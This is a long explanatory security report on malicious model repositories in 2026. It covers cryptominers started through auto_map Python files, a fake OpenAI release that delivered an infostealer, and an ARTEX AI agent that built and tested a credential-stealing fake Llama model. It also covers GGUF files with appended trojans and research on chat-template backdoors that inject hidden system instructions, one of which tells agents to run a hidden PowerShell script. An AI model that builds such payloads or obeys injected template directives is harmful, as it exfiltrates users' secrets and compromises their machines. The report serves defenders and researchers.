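The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no real model. Its script installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's hardware to earn money for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed competing miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, an isolated environment in which companies often run such software, and take over the server hosting it.

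Antipov warns that deleting the miner doesn't guarantee the backdoor is gone. Server owners are advised to check the whole system and replace any passwords and keys the malware could reach.

Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy under another account was still available.

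Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged qwen2-tiny. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do. Working that out is harder than finding a forbidden function in a pickle, because Python files are normal in model repositories and can do many things legitimately.

This attacker was almost certainly a criminal. Pluto estimates that the main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in, though a short test job finishing on its own would have looked the same.

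Pluto does not name the person or group responsible, but believes the operator speaks Chinese, based on comments in the code, C2 servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity. Comments can come with copied code and anyone can rent a server, so the evidence points only to a language and perhaps a time zone.

### What a file's size can show

A weights file must be at least as large as the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. Someone can therefore check whether a file is large enough to hold the model it is supposed to contain before downloading anything.

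The configuration of the fake Qwen2 model from March listed 24 layers and a "hidden size" of 896, the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each layer of such a model includes a table of 896 by 896 weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, one table takes up 1.6 MB, more than 150 times the size of the whole file, so the file could not have held the model described in the configuration.

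The analyst expected about 300 MB of weights, roughly 30,000 times the file's actual size of 10.2 KB. That estimate would suit a heavily compressed version, but it is low for an ordinary copy. The smallest Qwen2 model has these dimensions and about half a billion weights, which need about 1 GB at two bytes each. Most of the 10.2 KB was probably empty, because Python's standard tool for making tar archives pads them to a multiple of 10,240 bytes, which is exactly the length of this file.

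A scanner could make the same comparison from the configuration file and the list of file sizes, without opening the archive. This would have helped here, because an unusual archive can confuse a scanner, but 10 KB is still too small for a language model. Hubs do not seem to rely on this check. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face gave no warning about a fake model with no weights, a case JFrog reported in November 2026.

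The check will produce many false alarms unless it is applied to the right file. Training software often leaves small, legitimate pickles beside the weights, for example to record the training settings. Adapters, which modify an existing model, are much smaller than that model. Developers also publish tiny models for testing software. Copying a repository with Git but without its extension for large files leaves a text file of about 130 bytes in place of the weights.

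A small file is suspicious only when it is supposed to hold the weights of a much larger model. The repository then does not match its description, which is reason enough not to load it, even though the cause may be a broken upload rather than malware.

A plausible file size is weak evidence that a model is safe. The tiny networks in the two reverse-shell models from Taiwan needed only about 29 KB at four bytes per weight, and the files were twice that size. They and the altered ResNet18 would have passed a size check because all three contained real weights alongside the payload. Pluto's fakes were harder for a suspicious user to spot by size than the one from March, since people expect a model called "tiny" to be small. But checking whether qwen2-tiny contained any weights would have exposed it.

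### Why downloads are not victims

Antipov reports that Pluto's 31 repositories were downloaded more than 32,000 times and repeats the researchers' warning that this is not the number of infected servers. Other reports are less careful about this distinction. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counts 2,428 downloads of five malicious models and calls them victims in the title.

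A download counter records requests for files, so one person may add several downloads, and a server that fetches a model each time it starts may add hundreds. Automated systems add more, as they probably did with the fake Alibaba packages on PyPI, and the uploader's own tests may also count. In the case that ThreatRoundup describes, the payload ran 14 seconds after the upload on the same machine that had made it, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

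An uploader can also make a repository look popular by requesting the same file repeatedly. The inflated download count can mislead users, who may take it as a sign that others have tried the model and found it safe.

In Pluto's figures, qwen2-tiny alone had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, nearly nine-tenths of the total. The other 30 repositories averaged roughly 120 each, close to the 108 downloads of the fake Qwen2 model from March. Numbers this low could come largely from automated systems and the uploader. The qwen2-tiny figure is harder to explain. Automated tests of AI software often use tiny models and may download them again on every run, so a few such systems could account for thousands of downloads, but so could deliberate inflation. Antipov's article gives no breakdown that would settle the question.

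If every download had infected a separate server, the $5,000 in the main wallet would come to about 16 cents per server. A server with graphics cards should earn more than that within a few days. Unless the attacker had other wallets that Pluto did not find, either most of the downloads never led to a working miner or the miners were removed very quickly.

Even a real person who downloads a hijacked model is not necessarily a victim. They have to load it in a way that runs the payload, on an operating system the payload supports. Pluto's models required `trust_remote_code` to be turned on, and the March model required a version or setting of PyTorch that allowed the call. A trojan or reverse shell must then reach the attacker's server, which a firewall may prevent. Nor was everyone who downloaded a fake OpenAI repository, which had over 200,000 downloads in May 2026, necessarily a victim.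 In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer directs its advice to people who had also run one of the repository's scripts.

Hugging Face's download count can also understate how many machines loaded a model, because a company may download it once, keep it in an internal store and load it on many machines. The nine machines that Pluto saw could have shared a single copy. The count also excludes copies on other hubs, such as ModelScope.

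A company that learns of a hijacked model should therefore ignore the public counter and search its internal stores and download folders for the file. It should then check which machines loaded the model, and whether any of them contacted the attacker's server or began using their graphics cards when no job was scheduled.

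## Malicious code shipped beside the weights in 2026

The cryptominer that Pluto Security found started from a Python file in the repository, not from the weights. Two other campaigns in 2026 depended on Python files. In May, a repository posing as an OpenAI release told visitors to run a script that fetched a password stealer. In November, an AI agent published a fake Llama model, tested it on its own machine and leaked its own keys.

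### How a repository's own code gets to run

A model repository is a folder that contains the weights and other files. These usually include a model card (the documentation that visitors see), files for splitting text into the units the model processes, and `config.json`, a text file that gives the model's design and dimensions. The folder can also contain Python files.

There is a good reason to allow this. Transformers has its own code for common designs such as Llama and Qwen2, but someone who invents a new design has to supply the missing code. They publish it next to the weights and add an entry named `auto_map` to `config.json`. A harmless entry looks like this:

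```
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig",
  "AutoModel":  "modeling_example.ExampleModel"
}
```

The left side lists general-purpose Transformers classes, which the user's program calls. The right side lists two Python files from the repository, each followed by the class that Transformers should take from it. When the user loads the model, Transformers downloads these files and imports them. A payload in one of them can run during the import, before Transformers reads any weights. A user can trigger it just by looking up the model's settings.

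As the blog Hive Security explains, Transformers runs a repository's Python code only if the user's program sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which is off by default. By setting it, the user agrees to run a program written by the repository's owner with all the user's own rights, although the option's name sounds like a judgement about the quality of the code.

Users who agree to run a repository's code may also run code they have not read. Unless the program specifies a version, Transformers uses whatever the repository contains at the time, so an owner can publish harmless code and replace it later. ThreatRoundup therefore advises users to read the Python files and then specify the exact version they read. An `auto_map` entry can also point to code in a different repository. That code does not appear among the files on the model's page, and users have to specify its version separately.

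Many legitimate models need the option, so people get used to copying it from instructions without asking why it is there.

Leaving the option off is a good but imperfect safeguard. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. Despite the safeguard, the flaws let a malicious repository run its code on any machine that loaded it. Keras's safe mode has also been bypassed.

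### Why a clean scan of the weights is not enough

A scanner that examines only the weights can miss malicious code in other files. For example, a repository may hold genuine safetensors weights, which contain no instructions, so the scanner correctly finds nothing wrong with them. But `config.json` may direct Transformers to a malicious Python file in the same folder, which the scanner never opened.

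The usual advice to prefer safetensors to pickle can therefore make users feel safer than they are. Converting the weights to safetensors removes the pickle but leaves `auto_map` and the Python files unchanged.

A simple text search can check `config.json` for an `auto_map` entry. An entry shows that the repository is set up to run its own code, but not that it is malicious. A company whose models all use designs built into Transformers has enough reason to refuse any repository with this entry. The search won't find a script that the user has to start by hand, like the one in the fake OpenAI repository.

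### The fake OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified malicious code in a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository's model card was a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's PDF about the model.

The only difference in the copy was an instruction to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. HiddenLayer describes no `auto_map` entry and no use of `trust_remote_code`. The victims started the attacker's program themselves, so the safe defaults in Transformers and PyTorch could not have helped them. The repository still fits the definition of a hijacked model, since anyone who followed its directions for using the model ran the payload.

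At a glance, and when run, loader.py looked like a model loader. It began with a dummy model, an invented dataset and fake training output. Then it called a function whose name suggested an integrity check, which tests whether a file is undamaged. This function fetched a short text from a public website where anyone can post, and passed the command in it to PowerShell without opening a window. If a step failed, the script hid the error.

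Like other stagers, loader.py let the attacker change the payload without changing the repository. A scanner that read every file on Hugging Face would have found only the code that fetched the command. That code should have been enough to raise suspicion, because a model loader ordinarily has no reason to take commands from a public posting site and run them in a hidden window.

Linux and macOS users got no malware, because those systems don't normally have PowerShell and the attacker's command was for Windows. The Linux and macOS instructions mainly made the page look complete.

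On Windows, the command downloaded and ran a second script from a domain that resembled a blockchain service's address. If the script lacked administrator rights, it requested them, which triggered the usual Windows confirmation prompt. This was probably the victim's best chance to notice something wrong, though people expect such prompts when installing software. The script then downloaded the final program, set Microsoft Defender to ignore it, and launched it with system-level rights through a scheduled task named like the Edge browser's updater.

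### What the password stealer took

The final program was an infostealer of about 1 MB, written in the programming language Rust. It first looked for signs that an analyst was watching, such as a debugger or a virtual machine, and tried to switch off two Windows features that security products use to observe programs. Eight collectors then worked in parallel. Between them they gathered:

- saved passwords and cookies from Chrome, Firefox and related browsers
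- Discord account data
- cryptocurrency wallets, including files that hold recovery phrases
- settings of programs for remote access and file transfer
- screenshots of every monitor

The stolen cookies matter as much as the passwords because websites use session cookies to recognise people who have already logged in. A thief who copies one may not need the password or the code from the victim's phone.

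The script deleted the scheduled task seconds after using it, and HiddenLayer found that this stage left nothing to restart the malware after a reboot. But an infostealer can do all its damage in one run, so an investigator who finds no malware running a week later can't conclude that the machine was never infected.

HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to wipe the machine rather than try to clean it, and not to log in to anything from it before wiping it. It then recommends using a different machine to replace every password and key stored on the wiped one, end all browser sessions, and move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet.

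### How the repository reached the top of the trending list

Before Hugging Face disabled it, the repository was first on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

The usernames are strong evidence that the likes were fake. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten followed neither pattern. Plenty of real people choose usernames like these, but two patterns would not account for more than 98% of a real crowd.

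HiddenLayer offers no comparable analysis of the downloads. A script could easily produce an average of nearly four downloads a second for 18 hours, but that rate would be very surprising for a small tool from an unknown account. Some downloads were probably genuine, though, because the fake activity had put the repository on the trending list, where real users would see it. Nobody has published how many people ran the malicious script on Windows, which is the number that matters most.

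Reaching the top of that list made the repository visible to real users, which most earlier uploaders had not managed. The attacker chose a new product that people were already looking for, copied its documentation and faked its popularity, none of which required knowledge of model files.

### Links to other campaigns

Some of the accounts that had liked the repository also followed a user named anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories under that name, all uploaded on 24 April, whose names referred to well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Each contained a loader.py nearly identical to the one in the fake OpenAI release, which fetched its command from the same web page.

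The shared followers are weak evidence on their own, because a seller of fake likes could have served two unrelated customers. The shared web page is much stronger evidence, because whoever controlled it decided what all seven repositories would do to a victim's machine. One person or group therefore very probably ran them all. If so, the operator had been active on Hugging Face for almost two weeks before HiddenLayer noticed the fake OpenAI repository.

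HiddenLayer calls this campaign "possibly linked" to another. On 26 April, the domain that supplied the infostealer was also serving a different program, which contacted a C2 server already known from the other campaign. In that campaign, documented by the security company Panther, an npm package with a deceptively familiar name installed an implant called WinOS 4.0. One operator may have attacked users of both sites, or someone may have been distributing malware for several clients from the same server.

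### A fake Llama model built by an AI agent

ARTEX is an open-source attack framework that uses language models. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Its developer released it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet.

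On 24 November, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, supposedly an adapted version of a small Llama model. JFrog described the case the same day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of that analysis, JFrog has high confidence that an ARTEX agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 built, uploaded and tested the model. The repository contained a program that steals passwords and keys, and three ways to start it or a similar attack.

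| Route | Default that blocks it | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Python files named in `auto_map` | `trust_remote_code` is off | Anyone whose program turns it on |
| Two malicious pickle files | `weights_only` is on in PyTorch 2.6 and later | Users of older versions, and programs that turn it off |
| Code in the chat template | Transformers runs templates in a sandbox, which limits what they can do | Servers that run templates without a sandbox |

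Current versions of both libraries, with their default settings, would have protected a user from all three. The agent had collected known techniques that the developers of the main libraries had already dealt with. It was most likely to succeed against servers that were less carefully configured or ran other software.

Once started, the program read the environment variables of its own process and the first process in the container. These are settings a program receives when it starts, and companies often use them to pass passwords and keys to their servers. The program also looked for the token that a program uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, and gathered details about the machine and its graphics cards.

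### How the agent robbed itself

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran successfully in a test on the machine where it was made. It collected secrets from its environment, as it would have done on a victim's server, and posted them to Hugging Face. The secrets included ARTEX's key for its language model, its database password and a list of its tasks.

The leak gave JFrog unusually direct evidence because it exposed the tool's own settings. By contrast, HiddenLayer had to guess who was behind the 2022 stagers from the history of a few internet addresses. The settings showed that the same installation was running a phishing server and a pool of relays that routed traffic through home internet connections, but they did not show who controlled it. A criminal seems most likely, though a tester might also run a phishing server and, only somewhat less plausibly, such a relay pool.

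A careful person would have tested the program on a machine with nothing worth stealing. The agent also named some of its files configuration_evil.py and modeling_evil.py, which would have alerted anyone who checked the file list before loading the model.

### The model without weights

The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader, the code that loads the files used to split text into tokens, would handle them. Five hours after publishing the fake Llama model, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights.

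The file list alone showed that the model was fake, because it included no weights. An attack through `auto_map` doesn't need them, since the Python files run first. Without weights, there were also no pickles for a scan to flag, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Leaving out the weights was reasonable for the attacker, because current versions of PyTorch would have blocked the pickles anyway.

The new program had a narrower target. It searched for a particular model folder, Hugging Face's download folder, and the settings of three programs that servers commonly use to store data and exchange messages. ThreatRoundup suggests that this combination points to one specific platform for running models.

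If that is right, the operator may not have needed to fool a human. Some platforms load any public model a customer names, so an attacker could sign up and name the malicious one. That would explain why the agent put so little effort into disguise and why it was interested in how a loader treats malformed files. This is a guess, because nobody has reported that a platform loaded either model.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Both places meant to receive stolen data were empty, and JFrog found no victim other than the agent.

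### Why there was no ordinary C2 server

The stolen data went to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. The program contained a token that let it add files there, and it uploaded the data the way a developer uploads a new version of a model. The attacker didn't have to rent a server or register a domain, and defenders had no suspicious address to block.

The method has drawbacks for the attacker. It only carries data out, so the operator can't type commands as they could through a reverse shell. Anyone who reads the program can find the token, and Hugging Face can cut off the whole operation by disabling one account. Companies can also defend against it, because loading a model only requires downloading. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download files from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to its repositories.

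Using a hub only to store malware or stolen data is different from publishing a malicious model. According to Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026), the npm package js-logger-pack downloaded its implant from Hugging Face and sent stolen files to private datasets there, without anybody loading a model. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face itself is also separate, because it began with a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

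### What the agent saved its operator

Making a hijacked model was easy before ARTEX. Mythic's users had a ready-made wrapper for it in 2022, and Wood thought that anyone able to operate a C2 system could do it. The agent mainly saved labour. In about five hours it published a model with three separate routes to execution, tested it, tried out nine malformed repositories and produced a new version for a different kind of server. A person could do the same, but would need to know something about Transformers, pickle, chat templates and Kubernetes, or spend time reading about them.

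It is unclear how much the operator contributed. They may have given the agent a single goal in the morning and left, or read the results of the first test and told it what to try next.

The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) also says it is for people with minimal computer skills. The fake Llama model only partly supports this. An unskilled operator could have obtained the working program, but would have been the least likely to foresee that testing it would publish their own keys.

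Experienced attackers also use the tool. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon. They used it to speed up work they were already doing, such as exploring networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Such groups would be better able to catch the agent's mistakes.

AI companies can't easily stop this by making their own models refuse. ARTEX works with language models from many suppliers, and the FBI found that most operators use Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These are cheap, and they complied without visible reluctance when the operator presented the work as penetration testing.

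The agent's work did not include persuading anyone to load the model. The fake OpenAI repository, which used an ordinary script and hundreds of fake admirers, was technically cruder than the agent's work but probably far more dangerous. An agent could also copy a model card or register accounts, which takes an attacker longer than writing the payload. For now, an attacker whose repository is removed has to work to build another one. The cryptomining campaign recovered from its first removals within days, and an agent that needs five hours to produce a new version could keep up that pace with little human work.

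## Windows malware hidden in GGUF files in November 2026

In the week the ARTEX agent published its fake Llama model, two other Hugging Face accounts offered malicious GGUF files to people who run language models on their own computers. An account named Mir2k hid a Windows trojan behind the weights of two models and made the models output requests for users to start it. Another, timdedid, tried to get AI agents to download and run a script. Düzgün, the researcher behind the Malspark project, found both campaigns on 26 November 2026 by scanning every public model repository on Hugging Face.

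Loading one of these GGUF files does not run any malicious code. A person or an AI agent has to run a command first, whereas a malicious pickle file runs its payload as it loads. The safe settings that protect against malicious pickle files therefore don't help here, but a user who ignores the odd command is not harmed.

### How a GGUF file is laid out

GGUF's designers wanted a single file to contain everything needed to run a model. The specification, which Debian distributes with its software, puts the parts in this order:

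```
model.gguf
├── header         the letters "GGUF", a version number and two counts
├── metadata       named entries: design, settings, vocabulary, chat template
├── tensor table   each tensor's name, shape, number type and position
├── padding        zeros, so that the weights start at a round position
└── weights        the numbers themselves
```

A runtime is the program that loads the model and produces its answers, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. It uses the table to calculate how many bytes each tensor needs, then reads that many from the position the table gives. The format has no equivalent of pickle's REDUCE, so a file cannot call a function.

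The header gives the number of tensors but not the length of the file, and runtimes ignore any extra bytes at the end. An analyst can find those bytes by calculating where the last tensor ends. Suppose the weights start at byte 1,024, and the last tensor begins 4,096 bytes after that and is 2,048 bytes long. The model then ends at byte 7,168. If the file is 10,000 bytes long, the runtime never reads the final 2,832 bytes, which could hold anything. A few bytes of padding can be normal, but several megabytes of extra data are not.

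The safetensors loader makes this check itself. According to Düzgün, it rejects a file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so a model with a program added at the end won't load. The check does not cover malware stored in the weights themselves, as in EvilModel, or the chat template, which a safetensors model keeps in a separate file.

### What the chat template does before each reply

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template builds that text and adds markers that show where each message begins and whether it is a user message, a model reply or the system message, which holds the developer's instructions. The runtime applies the template again before every reply.

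Templates are small programs in a language called Jinja. They have conditions and loops because many models need different text when, for example, they can use tools or reason before answering. An attacker can use the same features to add instructions every time or only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The instructions can go into the system message, which models learn to treat as authoritative. The chat window shows the user's message and the model's reply, but not the text the template built.

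### Poisoned templates in the laboratory

In July 2025, Fogel (2025) demonstrated the method for Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Fogel changed only the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The altered model told jokes and answered general questions as usual, but when someone asked for a web page, the template added its instructions and the model put a malicious script into the page.

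Fogel also found a weakness in how Hugging Face displayed templates. A repository often holds several GGUF files of the same model, compressed to different degrees, but its page showed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and poisoned ones in the others. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio's developers replied that users are responsible for choosing models they can trust.

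Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes how the company worked with researchers at Fujitsu to find out how widely the method works, which a test on one model could not show. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with one billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment they asked factual questions with a clean or a poisoned template, and with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase appeared, the poisoned template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

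Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and 14.8% with the poisoned template and its trigger phrase. Accuracy barely changed with only the phrase or only the poisoned template. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model's output said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son to go into medicine, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

In a second experiment, the template instructed the models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. They did so in 90% of cases when the address was meant to be visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% doesn't hold for encoded addresses.

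The researchers also ran three of the 18 models on four runtimes: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The success rate changed by less than 5% on average, which is expected because each runtime gives the model the same poisoned text.

Agents are a more serious target, since they act on what the model writes. In a test with a mock online shop, an agent using a poisoned Qwen3-14B sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. On two standard sets of agent tasks, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's instruction in 61% of triggered cases on the first set and 83% on the second. Qwen3-8B did so in 19% on the first set, mostly because its reasoning stayed on the user's task or reached the length limit.

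Most defences against malicious instructions made little difference, because they examine what users and websites send to the agent, and the template adds its text elsewhere. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate on the second set from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

A sandbox doesn't stop a poisoned template either, because the template needs only ordinary Jinja features to change what the model reads, and through that its output. In 2024 Patrick Peng reported a different flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp. It ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious one could run code on the computer. The developers fixed that flaw.

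Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face and later removed them. No scanner flagged the files. A person could have found the change by comparing each template with the original model maker's version, since the attack added fewer than ten lines. But many companies alter templates for good reasons, so a difference alone doesn't prove an attack.

### Mir2k's two models

Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k may have wanted to appear in search results as soon as the real models were released.

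The other two repositories held working models, which Mir2k uploaded on 22 and 24 November and advertised as "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed their tendency to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 such models in July. The label is a good lure because the original maker often doesn't offer an uncensored version, so users expect to get one from a stranger.

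After the last tensor, each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program called ollie. Mir2k added filler after one copy and compressed the other, which made both harder for a scanner to recognise. The models worked normally, and at first their chat templates were clean.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k replaced both templates on 26 November and again about nine hours later. The new templates added a system message in French that instructed the model to begin every answer with a particular PowerShell command. If the user ran the command, it copied ollie out of the model file and started it. The second version looked for the model file in more places than the first, so Mir2k had probably noticed that the first often failed.

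Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination of a program appended to a model file and a new template that leads users to start it. Without the command to start it, the program was as harmless as malware hidden in weights.

It is hard to say how many people would have run the command. Someone who had asked for help with a Windows problem might well have pasted it into PowerShell. But the line was also supposed to appear above a poem or a recipe, which should have made most users suspicious.

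### What ollie steals and how it reaches its operator

The program is a remote access trojan that also steals data and mines cryptocurrency. It collects:

- passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave
- data from the cryptocurrency wallets Phantom and MetaMask
- keystrokes and the contents of the clipboard
- pictures from the screen and the webcam

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that ollie can't read passwords protected by Chrome's newer "app-bound" encryption. The program mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle.

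To reach its operator, ollie uses Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays to hide who is talking to whom. The C2 server is an onion service, which computers can reach only through Tor and which doesn't reveal its internet address, so analysts have no address to look up, as they did with the 2022 stagers. The Tor software takes up about 10.25 MB of the program's 11.47 MB. Using Tor may give the infection away, because few office computers have a reason to connect to it and a company can treat such a connection as a warning.

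The program, ollie, is hard to remove. A scheduled task starts it again every ten minutes, and other processes restart it if it stops. It also marks itself as a critical Windows process, so ending it crashes the computer. KIberblick advises owners to disconnect a suspect machine from the network and not to end the process themselves. The program also tries to gain administrator rights without the usual Windows prompt, but the code for this is broken.

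Mir2k was almost certainly a criminal, because a researcher would not need to steal wallets and mine Monero to prove that a GGUF file can carry a program. ThreatRoundup found no link between either account and a known group, and the French text is weak evidence of where the operator comes from.

### The timdedid models and AI agents

The timdedid account published the same file in three repositories on 21 and 22 November, under names that described it as an uncensored model for cybersecurity work. The file contained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a poisoned template, but no hidden program.

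If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive instructing an agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The script was on a WordPress site that the attacker had apparently broken into. Düzgün could not retrieve it, so its purpose is unknown.

In an ordinary chat program, the directive could produce a strange answer at worst. An agent with shell access might run the command without its user noticing, unless the agent had to ask for approval first. The trigger is so common that most users would soon set it off.

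The choice of model probably made the attack less effective. A model with 1.7 billion weights is very small for an agent and might not follow the directive or use the tool correctly. Fogel and colleagues found that this kind of attack worked better on models that followed instructions better, though they didn't establish the cause. They did not test a Qwen model this small, and nobody has reported an agent running the timdedid script.

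Both campaigns differ from a pickle attack in what starts the payload, and so in what can stop it:

| | Malicious pickle | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's program is | In the pickle or on a server | At the end of the GGUF file | On a website |
| What loading the file does | Runs the payload | Nothing harmful | Nothing harmful |
| Who or what starts the program | The pickle machine | A user who runs the command | An agent that runs the command |
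| What prevents it | Limits on the functions a pickle can call | Not running the command | No shell access, or a person who approves each command |

### Why one check at download was not enough

Anyone who read Mir2k's templates on 24 or 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them, but from 26 November the same repositories supplied different files. If a company had checked one of the models before the change, approved the repository by name, and downloaded the model again for a new server a few days later, it would have received the poisoned template, and its earlier approval would still have covered the download.

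A check of the whole file would have worked better, because ollie was there from the start and left more than enough unread bytes for the check to flag. An ordinary virus scan was less likely to help. KIberblick points out that, according to Hugging Face's own documentation, the site scans only files smaller than 2 GB for viruses. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 GB even at four bits each, so the site's antivirus program probably never scanned it.

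Mir2k may have waited to change the templates so that the models could collect downloads while they looked clean. But the delay also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because a new template on the hub doesn't change existing copies. People who downloaded the models before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction that would have led them to start it. Alternatively, Mir2k may not have finished the trigger earlier, which would fit with the two versions in one day.

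As with a repository's Python files, defenders should approve one exact version of a GGUF file. KIberblick also recommends recording the file's SHA-256 hash and giving everyone in the company that copy. Each new version needs its own check. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody checked, so it is only as reliable as that check.

An attacker can also tamper with a model already on the user's machine. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw when it used Ollama on Windows. The setup exposed a control interface that required no password. A malicious web page could have used this interface to plant lasting instructions in the local model, and checking the original download would not have revealed them.

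### Downloads, takedown and the copy on Ollama

By 27 November the five models had been downloaded 2,428 times, with 1,946 downloads for Mir2k's two models and 482 for timdedid's three. A large share of the Mir2k downloads probably contained the clean template, since the first model had been available for four days when the template changed, but the exact share is unknown. No one has published a count of infected computers.

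Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November for breaking its content policy. The counters had kept rising, and Faisal gives a total of 2,807 for that day.

Nearly everything known about the two campaigns comes from Düzgün, but KIberblick checked some of it independently on 29 November. It confirmed from Hugging Face's records that the five repositories were disabled, but found a copy of the timdedid model still available in Ollama's public library, where its page showed 173 downloads. The copy's listed SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file, so it was the same model with the same template. ThreatRoundup still listed the Ollama copy on 2 December and did not report its removal.

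Neither takedown would remove the files from users' machines. KIberblick recommends using the published hashes to find renamed copies. For the timdedid models, the command logs of any AI agents are also worth checking, because they may show whether an agent fetched the script.

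## How easy these attacks are to make and to detect

Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories among all the public models on Hugging Face, and the ARTEX agent published two malicious models within about five hours. Results like these suggest that hijacked models are the easiest attacks on AI models to perform and to detect.

Making a malicious model file is very easy, though a few other attacks are nearly as easy. Detecting one is harder. An analyst who opens the right file can often recognise the payload in minutes, but antivirus products have missed plain reverse shells, and a hub that checks millions of files can get far more false alarms than real ones.

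### What it takes to make one

A pickle attack needs no software flaw, because calling functions is part of what the format does. An attack through a web browser, by contrast, usually needs a flaw in the browser and stops working once the developers fix it. A pickle attack also requires the attacker to write little software. According to Trail of Bits, a single Fickling command can create a malicious pickle, and attack frameworks supply the payload. The pickles that HiddenLayer found in 2022 carried ready-made stagers from such frameworks.

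Making these attacks involves no machine learning. The attacker doesn't have to train a model or use a graphics card, and can leave every weight unchanged. An AI agent can also write the code, as one did for the fake Llama model that ThreatRoundup describes.

A backdoor in the weights takes more work, but less than one might expect. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes putting the same backdoor into five coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The altered models still fixed security bugs correctly, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, they also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". In tests with 941 prompts, the line appeared in every kernel fix and in no other.

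Mada worked alone and trained each model on a single graphics card. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30. Preparing the training data, about 2,500 examples in most runs, was probably harder. Two-thirds of the examples were clean, and many of those showed the same bugs in other operating systems, so that the model would learn to react only to Linux. Adding a reverse shell to a pickle requires neither training nor training data.

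Attacks that don't use pickle can also be easy to make. The poisoned chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested needed fewer than ten added lines, and the fake OpenAI release used an ordinary Python script that victims ran themselves.

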